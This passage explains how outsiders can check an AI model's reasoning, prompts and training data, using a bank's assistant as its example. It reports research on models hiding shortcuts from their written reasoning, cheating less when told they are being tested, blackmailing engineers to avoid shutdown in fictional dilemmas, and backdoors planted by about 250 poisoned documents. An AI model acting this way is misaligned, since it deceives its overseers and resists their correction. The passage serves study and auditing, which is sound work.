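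Training can make the reasoning even less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If shortcuts also increased by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

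In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change in the other run, though two runs are a small sample. A bank that buys a model can't tell from reasoning that looks candid whether the developer ever penalized candor.

Written reasoning may also come to cover less of a model's computation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model does some of its reasoning outside the written sequence. If a model can do harder calculations without text, fewer of them would have to appear in its written reasoning. The alternative is to examine the model's internal values, which requires access to its weights. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which simple classifiers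 applied to these values predicted a model's use of a hint before it had written any reasoning, and did so as accurately as another model that read the whole text.

### Testing the lines of a prompt

The bank can test what its instructions do by changing them. Suppose one line of the system prompt tells the assistant to remind travelers to report their travel dates. The bank deletes the line and asks the assistant 20 travel questions. If the reminder disappears, the assistant relied on the line. If the reminder still appears in 18 of the answers, the model's weights would have produced it anyway.

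The result holds only for the model tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, reports adding one sentence to a task designed to tempt models into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the sentence and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. This was a quick test of one task, chosen because the effect looked large, but it suggests that the same declared line can change one model's behavior a great deal and its predecessor's hardly at all. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* likewise advises customers on how to handle instructions they wrote for earlier models.

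A model may also react to unstated signs that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal values of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated conversations, and in 43 percent of them found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected one of its choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no indication of how the choices changed. The bank should therefore make its test questions look like ordinary customer messages. Otherwise, it may measure only how the assistant behaves when it detects a test.

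With these precautions, the bank could publish its prompt and tool descriptions, noting which lines changed the current model's answers. A customer could then confirm that the bank never told the assistant to recommend its most expensive account. If the assistant recommended it anyway, the published prompt would rule out an instruction from the bank as the cause, and the bank would have to look for the cause in the model's training.

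## Whether behavior can be traced to training data

Suppose the bank's assistant keeps recommending the most expensive account although nothing in the prompt favors that account, and the developer of the base model has released all its training data, as the Olmo and Apertus teams did. The list is now complete, but it covers some 6 billion documents, and the bank wants to know which of them led to the recommendation. Researchers call this problem training data attribution. Retraining the model without each document in turn would take some 6 billion runs, so researchers either search the data for text that resembles the model's answer or estimate how removing a document would have changed the answer.

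### Searching for matching text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search tool for the open OLMo models. It covers all the training data of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in four steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. An index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order makes this fast, much as a dictionary does.
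2. It keeps the stretches with the least common words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and the whole answer.

The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to trace an answer of average length. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool showed training documents containing those words, usually with a link to the original web page so that a reader could judge the source.

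Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. If the bank's assistant calls an account "ideal for frequent travelers", the search may find that phrase on another bank's website, even if the recommendation came from thousands of pages with different wording. The search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 paper on tracing computer code, tested the effect of renaming a program's variables. Each new name interrupts the match, and on snippets longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method.

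In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) extend the distinction between support and cause from citations to training data. Text search finds text that supports an answer, but the bank needs to find what caused it. Text search is enough, for example, for a newspaper that wants to know whether a model is repeating its articles, because it doesn't matter to the newspaper which copy the model learned from.

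### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a finished model would differ if one training example had counted slightly less. Statisticians devised the method in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. As before, let z be a training example and m a measurement of the model, such as the probability that it recommends the expensive account. The calculation has three ingredients:

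- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The loss L is a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. Its gradient has one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so it shows which way the example pulled the weights during training.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves around the finished weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull of one example into a movement of the weights. In a steep direction the other examples hold the weights in place, and losing z hardly moves them. In a flat direction they move further.
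- ∇m is the gradient of the measurement. It turns the movement of the weights into a change in behavior.

With n training examples, the estimate is

change in m after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇m · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, which is the fee it outputs, and its training data are four price lists, an old one giving 2 percent and three others giving 2.5 percent. If the loss on a list with fee x is ½(w − x)², training sets w to the average, 2.375. The gradient of the loss on the old list is 2.375 − 2 = 0.375. The curvature is 1, and because m is the weight itself, ∇m is also 1. The formula predicts that removing the old list will raise the fee by 0.375/4, or about 0.094. The actual rise is 0.125, because the other three lists average 2.5.

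The estimate is too low because the formula calculates the effect of slightly reducing the example's importance, then scales that effect up proportionally to represent complete removal. In this simple model, the error shrinks as the data grow and falls below 1 percent with 400 price lists.

Applying the formula to large neural networks raises other problems that more data does not solve. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training ended at a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions, in which case H may have no inverse. Researchers usually repair this by adding a small constant to a simplified version of H, but earlier work found that with such repairs the formula no longer estimates the effect of removing training data.

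Size is a further obstacle. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the gradient for a single example takes up 16 gigabytes, according to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026). H has an entry for every pair of weights, or 64 quintillion entries for that model. Practical methods therefore use a substitute for H. The widely used EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller tables. TrackStar also compresses the gradients. The crudest methods leave H out and compare only the gradients.

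### Checking the estimates

The standard check compares predictions with models that researchers have actually retrained:

1. Remove a random 1 percent of the training examples.
2. Add up the estimated effects of the removed examples to predict how m will change.
3. Retrain the model without those examples and measure m.
4. Repeat with many other random selections, and compare the ranking of the predictions with the ranking of the results.

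The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this check on GPT-2, which has about 125 million parameters, by repeating its fine-tuning 400 times.

| Method | What it uses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
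| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

*MAGIC* avoids the Hessian. It runs the training while saving the model's states, then works backward from the answer. At each step it calculates how the answer would have changed if each example in that step had counted slightly more or less, and adds up the results. It keeps the random seed fixed, so its estimates apply to the particular model the bank bought. It reached 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, where EK-FAC and another common method did no better than guessing. Its accuracy falls as the share of removed data grows, because it too estimates the effect of a large change by extending that of a small one in a straight line.

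However, answering each question costs three to five times as much as training the model. For a model like the largest Olmo 3, whose training run cost $2.75 million, explaining one answer would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents a method for spreading the cost over many questions. With a budget of 50 for 500 questions, the method reached 39 percent of MAGIC's score on a 92-million-parameter model, about the same as SOURCE in the table.

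### The largest models

The tests on Gemma-2B and GPT-2 traced only fine-tuning data. Pretraining is much harder to check. *GRASP* (2026) reports predicting the results of retraining on different subsets of a 10-billion-token web collection better than other scalable methods, but its model had only 50 million parameters. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the 2024 paper that introduced TrackStar, traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter model through 160 billion tokens of pretraining text. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, an ordinary word search was better at finding the passages that stated the facts.

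Quirke and colleagues ran the clearest of the retraining checks on larger models. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, most of them related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10 percent raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10 percent at random. This is good evidence that the method found tokens that mattered as a group, but it doesn't show that any one token's score was right. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) describes a similar removal test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

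Beyond that size, researchers have used checks that need less computation. Heo and colleagues traced the post-training data of models with up to 32 billion parameters, and judged their compressed estimates by how closely these matched EK-FAC's. On GPT-2, methods that matched EK-FAC more closely also predicted the results of retraining better. But a method could match EK-FAC perfectly and still be wrong about the data's influence, since EK-FAC's own correlation with retraining was only 0.26 in Quirke and colleagues' test.

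Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, scaled their method up to the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. They trained the model for one more step on the examples the method ranked highest and checked whether the answer became more probable. The average gain was 0.39 percent, compared with 0.18 percent for an older method. Adding a training step is a different test from removing data. Matlin and colleagues point out that data which helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, so a page that taught the model a fee early in training could have no effect in an extra step at the end.

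Scoring a whole pretraining collection would take a feasible amount of computing, but checking whether the scores were right would be expensive. Heo and colleagues needed about a quarter of a second per example for the 32-billion-parameter model, and reduced the stored gradient for each example from 62 gigabytes to 116 kilobytes. At that rate, scoring 6 billion documents would take 17 days on 1,024 processors, and the stored gradients would fill about 700 terabytes. Checking the scores by repeating Quirke and colleagues' 400 retrainings on the largest Olmo 3 would cost $1.1 billion.

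### Tracing a fact

The bank might settle for knowing which pages taught the model the 2.5 percent fee, which is a simpler request than an explanation of its assistant's sales advice. But facts are also difficult to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts that link two names, such as Paris and France. The model reliably knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts for which it had seen enough text. They then removed every sentence they could find that contained both names, along with many that contained only one, and trained a second model. The second model lost only 261 of the facts.

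The filter may have missed some sentences. The questions were also multiple choice, so the second model may have reached correct answers through related facts or by favoring answers that are generally common. Still, by the removal test, the model's correct answers about some 400 facts did not depend on the sentences that were the most obvious sources of those facts.

Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten sentences each attribution method ranked highest for each of the 261 facts that depended on the removed text. At most 26 percent of these sentences contained both names, or 35 percent for a second model trained on other text. Most of the rest mentioned only one name, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Not all of these are mistakes, because a model may need to see a name many times before it can learn anything about it. But an employee looking for the page with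 the wrong fee would find such a list hard to use. The methods did better on some points of grammar, where up to 86 percent of the top results contained the relevant construction.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found one reason for the poor results. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When a single document taught a fact, a method called TRAK found it about 90 percent of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught the same fact, TRAK found fewer than 10 percent of them, and EK-FAC found 45 percent. A plain word search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained unusual names.

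The evidence in a document usually lies in a few tokens, but the standard methods average over the whole text. The usual loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the gradient of the loss contains the factor

1 − p

A model that has learned the fee well may give "2.5" a probability of 0.99 when it reads the price list again. The factor is then 0.01, so the token for the fee adds almost nothing to the page's score. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. These changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and the data. Removing the factor also improved results in retraining tests on a separate set of facts.

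Matlin and colleagues describe a similar problem with toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Suppressing particular clusters of tokens, about 2 percent of the total, reduced it by a factor of four to ten. An inventory lists whole datasets, each of which may contain millions of documents, so even a correct entry describes the cause of the behavior very coarsely.

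### The size of an entry and the size of its effect

Both the transparency index and the European form ask developers mainly for their largest sources. This is sensible if large sources have large effects and small ones can be ignored.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 40 times as much other text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data.

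At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would make up about 0.004 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.0001 percent of the largest. They could all come from one website outside the top 10 percent of those crawled, and a developer could then fill in the European form correctly without naming that site. Even if the summary did name it, readers could not tell from the summary that this site mattered more than thousands of others.

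A full release of the data would let people search for such documents once someone had discovered the attack, but it would probably not reveal them beforehand. The finding also concerns text designed to change a model, and 250 ordinary pages about bank accounts would probably do much less. The proportions of the main sources matter for general abilities, so a summary of sources by size is still informative about those.

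### A trait that the data does not mention

Reading every document would not always help either. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
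3. The researchers fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it now says "cat" much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models. An influence function might assign high scores to some of the number lists, but a person reading them would see nothing about cats.

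Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that uses relatively little compute. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size is called its rank. In their experiments, the trait was passed on most strongly at intermediate ranks that varied by animal, with 8 the best for cats and 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It never appeared for some animals, such as dolphins, or in the open model Llama 3.1.

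The effect on the student also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. Before fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers under the original prompt but only 12.9 percent with no prompt. Applying the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

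These results make it unlikely that a model picks up hidden traits whenever it learns from another model's text. They don't show the effect is harmless, because many companies adapt models with LoRA and normally use a single system prompt in their products. Nief and colleagues also could not examine the OpenAI models, since OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

A fuller inventory would have helped here. The entry "10,000 lists of random numbers" looks harmless. If it also included the name of the model that generated the lists, a reader would know to compare the student with that teacher. But the trait came from the instruction given to the teacher. Neither the European form nor the G7 list has a field for the prompts used to generate synthetic data, though a developer could easily add one.

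### What kind of data, and what came before it

Data that is openly about good behavior can also have effects that a reader would not expect from its description. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In earlier tests, for instance, models from several companies had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved the models' scores on it, but not in separate audits of their behavior.

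Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better. The model itself was not in danger in these conversations, yet its misbehavior on the test fell to about zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. A summary could accurately describe all of this material as "alignment data". A datasheet that gave the purpose and content of each set would let a buyer tell the sets apart, and a buyer who knew of these experiments could then ask whether the developer had trained on near-copies of the test. But Kutasov and colleagues had to train models to find out which set had the wider effect, because a datasheet alone would not have shown it.

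The effect of a dataset can also depend on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were supposed to follow, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, depending on which principles the earlier documents described. Two models' inventories could therefore list the same alignment dataset while the models behaved differently because of the earlier documents. A list of every training stage, in order, would at least show where the two models' training diverged.

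The bank could use such a list to look for likely causes of its assistant's sales advice. If the post-training data included a set of synthetic conversations in which a helpful adviser always suggests the premium product, that set would be an obvious candidate. The developer could then repeat the post-training without it, which costs far less than repeating the pretraining, and see whether the recommendation disappears. The bank can't run this test itself unless the developer has also released the model as it was before post-training.

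## Whether undeclared training data can be detected

Methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data require access to that data, and the developers of the best-known commercial models don't release theirs. Suppose the customer who once complained about the bank on a public forum asks the developer whether the training data includes her post, but gets no reply. If the developer's published summary mentions only broad categories of websites, her remaining option is to examine the model.

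Membership inference means using a model's behavior to test whether a given text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for programs that classify records, including hospital discharge records. Researchers have since adapted it to language models, but it works much less well on them than early results suggested.

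### How well the model predicts a text

Training on a text makes that text slightly more probable to the model. The simplest test therefore uses the score

L(d) = the average of log p over all the tokens in d

where d is the document and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A score closer to zero means that the model predicted the text better.

The score means little alone, because any language model predicts a standard legal notice well and a forum post full of nicknames and typing errors badly. To correct for this, a tester can use a reference model, which is a similar model whose training data did not include the text, and calculate

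L(d) under the tested model − L(d) under the reference model

Suppose the customer's post scores −3.10 under the bank's base model and −3.14 under a reference model, a difference of 0.04. To learn whether 0.04 is unusual, the tester calculates the same difference for 1,000 posts from the same forum that neither model can have seen. If ten of these differences exceed 0.09, a threshold of 0.09 has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The customer's difference is below that threshold, so the test does not flag her post.

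### Why early tests seemed to work

To measure how good such a test is, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). When developers kept their data secret, researchers often used dates to separate the two. The popular benchmark WikiMIA treats Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. Tests on such data reached AUROC scores of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

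But old and new articles differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. For example, a passage about a Chinese balloon over North America in 2023 is easy to tell from one about a hurricane in 2014. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports that Das and colleagues beat the best published tests on several benchmarks with simple classifiers that used only the texts and no model output.

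*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences. It used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data anyone can search, and matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. A classifier that only counted words then scored 0.50, no better than chance. The best of 18 membership tests averaged 0.68. One of the simplest tests, which adjusts the model's score for a text by how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it, did as well as any.

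When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, scores moved by up to 0.42, which could make a test that is no better than chance look nearly perfect.

### The strongest tests

Poor results could mean that the tests are weak or that training leaves too little trace to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to find out which by running one of the most powerful known tests at a scale nobody had attempted before:

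1. Train many reference models, each on a different random half of a collection of web pages.
2. For a given page, record how well each reference model predicts it. About half of these models trained on the page.
3. Compare the tested model's score with the typical scores of the models that trained on the page and of those that did not.

The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each test. When the tested model was trained on its data only once, and the amount of data suited its size, AUROC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made detection easier. One small model scored 0.620 after a single pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much.

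For many individual pages, the test's result depended on the random seed. Of the 1,000 pages it ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, whereas picking pages at random would have found about 500. A customer of a commercial model could not run this test, because it requires training dozens of similar models on similar data.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* comes closer to an ideal comparison. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. They used the original run by the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, as the reference. That run had the same seed and, apart from the insertions, the same data.

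A single exposure left a measurable trace. Among documents new to the model, the inserted one gained more probability than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs, and its tokens became about 2 percent more probable on average. But documents varied so much that the trace was rarely enough to identify a particular one. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the test detected 3.8 percent of the inserted documents.

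Most flags are wrong when true cases are rare, as with the detectors for claims made from memory. The table shows this for a hypothetical set of 100,000 documents.

| Share in the training data | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 of 200 | 998 of 99,800 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 190 of 5,000 | 950 of 95,000 | 17% |
| 50% | 1,900 of 50,000 | 500 of 50,000 | 79% |

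The customer's post might be easier to detect than most documents. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the test caught 52 percent of short posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. Repetition also made papers easier to detect. The test caught 41 percent of those inserted four times and 79 percent of those inserted eight times, though each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. After the model was post-trained into an assistant, 89 percent of the average effect remained.

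All these results depend on a reference model that nobody outside the experiment would have. Without one, no test detected more than 1.6 percent of the inserted documents at the same false-positive rate.

### Models that return only text

Companies that sell access to a model often return its text but not the token probabilities. Some tests therefore give the model the opening of a document, sample several continuations, and measure how closely they resemble the rest of the document. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, found that newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o were harder to test this way than older ones. They acknowledge that most of their benchmarks use dates to separate documents that were in the training data from those that were not. They also built a harder benchmark from old and new versions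 of the same Wikipedia articles.

In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) instead sample one word at a time and give partial credit for words with a similar meaning. On older benchmarks, their method beat earlier text-only tests by an average of 15.7 points on a 100-point AUROC scale. For newer models such as GPT-5, they built a benchmark with members from 2015 and 2016 and non-members from 2025. Because the two groups are nearly a decade apart, a test could again score well by telling old text from new, so a high score would be poor evidence that it detects training.

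A method from September 2026 estimates the missing probabilities from sampled text. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reports that it equals or beats many tests that use the real probabilities, but describes a reliable test for text-only models as an open problem. Even a perfect estimate would leave the customer no better off than someone testing an open model without a reference, and the results of such tests on well-matched texts are close to chance.

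### Why a high score is not proof

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that better tests of this kind would not help an accuser convince a judge. The accuser must show that a model not trained on the text would rarely score as high. Showing this directly would require training models without the text, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and could not afford the training.

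The usual substitutes all have weaknesses. Text written after the model's training data ends differs from that data in date and topic. Text from just before and just after that date is more similar, but the developer may have collected a particular source months earlier or added newer material later. Some researchers propose comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts, which avoids the problem of dates. But a finished article may be better written than its drafts, and publishing it changes what other people write.

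Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of publication with a hypothetical about *Harry Potter*. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still predict their text better with "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because it learned the name from reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the novels. The bank's fee schedule has the same problem if price comparison sites repeat its figures.

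*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* found that scientific papers in neither of its two training runs were about 4 percent more probable per token in the new run, which contained thousands of other papers. Including a particular paper in the training data raised its probability by only about another 2 percent. Without a matched comparison, an accuser could therefore mistake the effect of training on other documents in a field for evidence that the model was trained on a particular one.

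### Planting a random string

Zhang and colleagues recommend setting up the comparison before publication. The bank could draw a nine-digit number at random and hide it in the code of its fee page. Later it would measure how well the model predicts that number and how well it predicts the numbers the bank might have drawn instead. If the bank treats a place in the top k out of N possible numbers as a positive result, the false-positive rate is at most

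k / N

If the bank's choice of number had no influence on the training, the chance that its number ranks in the top k is k/N for any model, because only k numbers can occupy those places and the bank was equally likely to have drawn any of the N. With 1,000 possible numbers and k = 10, that chance is 1 percent. The string should be meaningless, so that nobody has a reason to quote it elsewhere.

The guarantee covers only false accusations, so a developer could still train on the bank's pages undetected. A short string seen once may leave too faint a trace to rank highly, and a developer's cleaning software may delete hidden code. Repeating the string on many pages would make detection more likely, but the bank can't add a string to pages that crawlers have already copied.

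A watermark spreads the random choice over a whole text by slightly favoring words selected with a secret key. A tester then looks for the same preference in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected watermarks when as little as 5 percent of the training text carried them. A single bank could supply that share of a small fine-tuning set, but not of a pretraining collection.

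### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about single documents adds up across a collection. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs and the exact reference model gave an 80 percent chance of detecting training on the inserted documents, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. With a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, the test needed 14 pairs. With the published version of the model from before this stage of training, which an outsider could actually obtain, it needed 87.

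Testing more documents does not correct for a poorly chosen comparison set. When the researchers used Stack Exchange posts as the comparison for 13 papers that were in neither training run, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

The bank could avoid this by writing two versions of each of 20 pages and tossing a coin to decide which one to publish. If the model learned from none of the published pages or their copies, each published version would have an even chance of scoring better than its unpublished partner, and 15 or more of the 20 would do so about 2 percent of the time. A positive result would show that the model learned from the published pages or copies of them, which may be all the bank wants to know. Without a close reference model, however, the bank would probably need far more than 20 pages to get a positive result.

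### Text that a model can recite

Zhang and colleagues also accept word-for-word output of a long and distinctive passage as evidence, because chance is not a plausible explanation for it. This evidence doesn't require comparing scores.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They counted a 50-token passage as memorized if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it exactly. That requires the model to give each token a probability of about 87 percent on average, which is very unlikely for unfamiliar prose. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost completely.

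All 200 books came from Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers are known to have used to train several models. A model can therefore train on a book without being able to reproduce its text. Hayes and colleagues found the same with web pages. Of the 713 training examples that their test ranked highest, recovering even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

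*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that some commercial models can also output near-verbatim book text, despite their developers' safeguards.

A German court has treated such memorization as copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ruled on November 11, 2025, that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this counts as reproduction under copyright law. European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the court also ordered OpenAI to disclose how much it had reproduced the lyrics and how much it had earned from them. A successful test can thus lead a court to order disclosure, though this ruling covers only nine songs. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according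 to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm.

The same court ruled against Suno, a company that generates music with AI, on July 31, 2026. The case concerned six well-known German songs (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*), and Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages. The court reasoned that a model must contain copies of the originals if people can get them back from it, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores an imperfect version of a work. The Freelance adds that this contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

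Cooper and colleagues think their findings will not clearly favor either side in US cases. Near-complete copies of some books weaken the claim that models hold only statistical patterns. But memorization varies so much from book to book that it is harder for authors to sue as a group.

### Reciting text that was removed

When a model recites a text, that is weaker evidence about its training dataset than about the model itself. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model and collected 50-token sequences from its training data that it could complete when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of them.

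Some sequences had near-copies that the filter missed, or shared shorter stretches with other documents. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the text. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1 percent. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the sequences it could complete were software licenses and other standard wording. If a model reproduces a distinctive chapter of a novel, that is much better evidence that it trained on the text than if it reproduces a copyright notice.

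Liu and colleagues also built fine-tuning datasets that shared no long sequence with a chosen text but still taught a model to complete it. A developer could do the same and then truthfully say that a search of the data found no match. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that paraphrases can preserve sensitive information without matching the original string. The customer probably cares less about her exact words than about what the model learned from them.

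### Finding test questions in the training data

Developers usually check whether a model trained on a published test by searching the training data for text that overlaps with it. Liu and colleagues report that the check for GPT-4 looked for a shared string of 50 characters and the check for Llama 3 looked for a shared run of eight tokens. Rewording can remove matches of any length, so a developer that trained on paraphrases of the banking test could report little or no overlap.

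Outsiders have a somewhat better chance of detecting test questions in training data than most other text. Shi and colleagues found that curated math data, such as the school-level problems in the GSM8K test, was considerably easier to detect than other kinds. They attributed this to the type of data, not the stage of training at which the model saw it. The finding may not extend to banking questions.

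Oren and colleagues devised a test in 2023 that uses the order of the questions instead. Suppose the banking test lists its 500 questions in random order. A model that was not trained on the file is no more likely to predict the questions best in that order than in any other. The tester scores how well the model predicts the questions in the published order and in 999 random orders. Without training on the file, the published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest, by the same reasoning as for a planted string. The test can miss training on the file if the developer shuffled the questions or trained on them separately, and it requires access to the model's probabilities.

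### What a result says about a declaration

A negative result from a weak test is little evidence that a text was absent from the training data. Suppose the customer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her post was in the training data, and she uses the test that detects 3.8 percent of training texts with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A negative result lowers the probability to 49.3 percent. If the test detected 79 percent, as it did for papers inserted eight times, a negative result would lower the probability to about 17.5 percent. Anyone who reports that a test found nothing should therefore also report how often it detects text that was in the training data.

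A positive result is more useful, provided the test's false-positive rate is known. If the detected text comes from a declared dataset, the result supports that entry and therefore the declaration's precision. If the text comes from elsewhere, the result may show that the list is incomplete, but only if no listed source could have contained the text. For example, detecting a string planted in the bank's fee page would contradict a developer's claim to have used only licensed books, but not a list that includes Common Crawl or "publicly available web pages", since either could contain that page.

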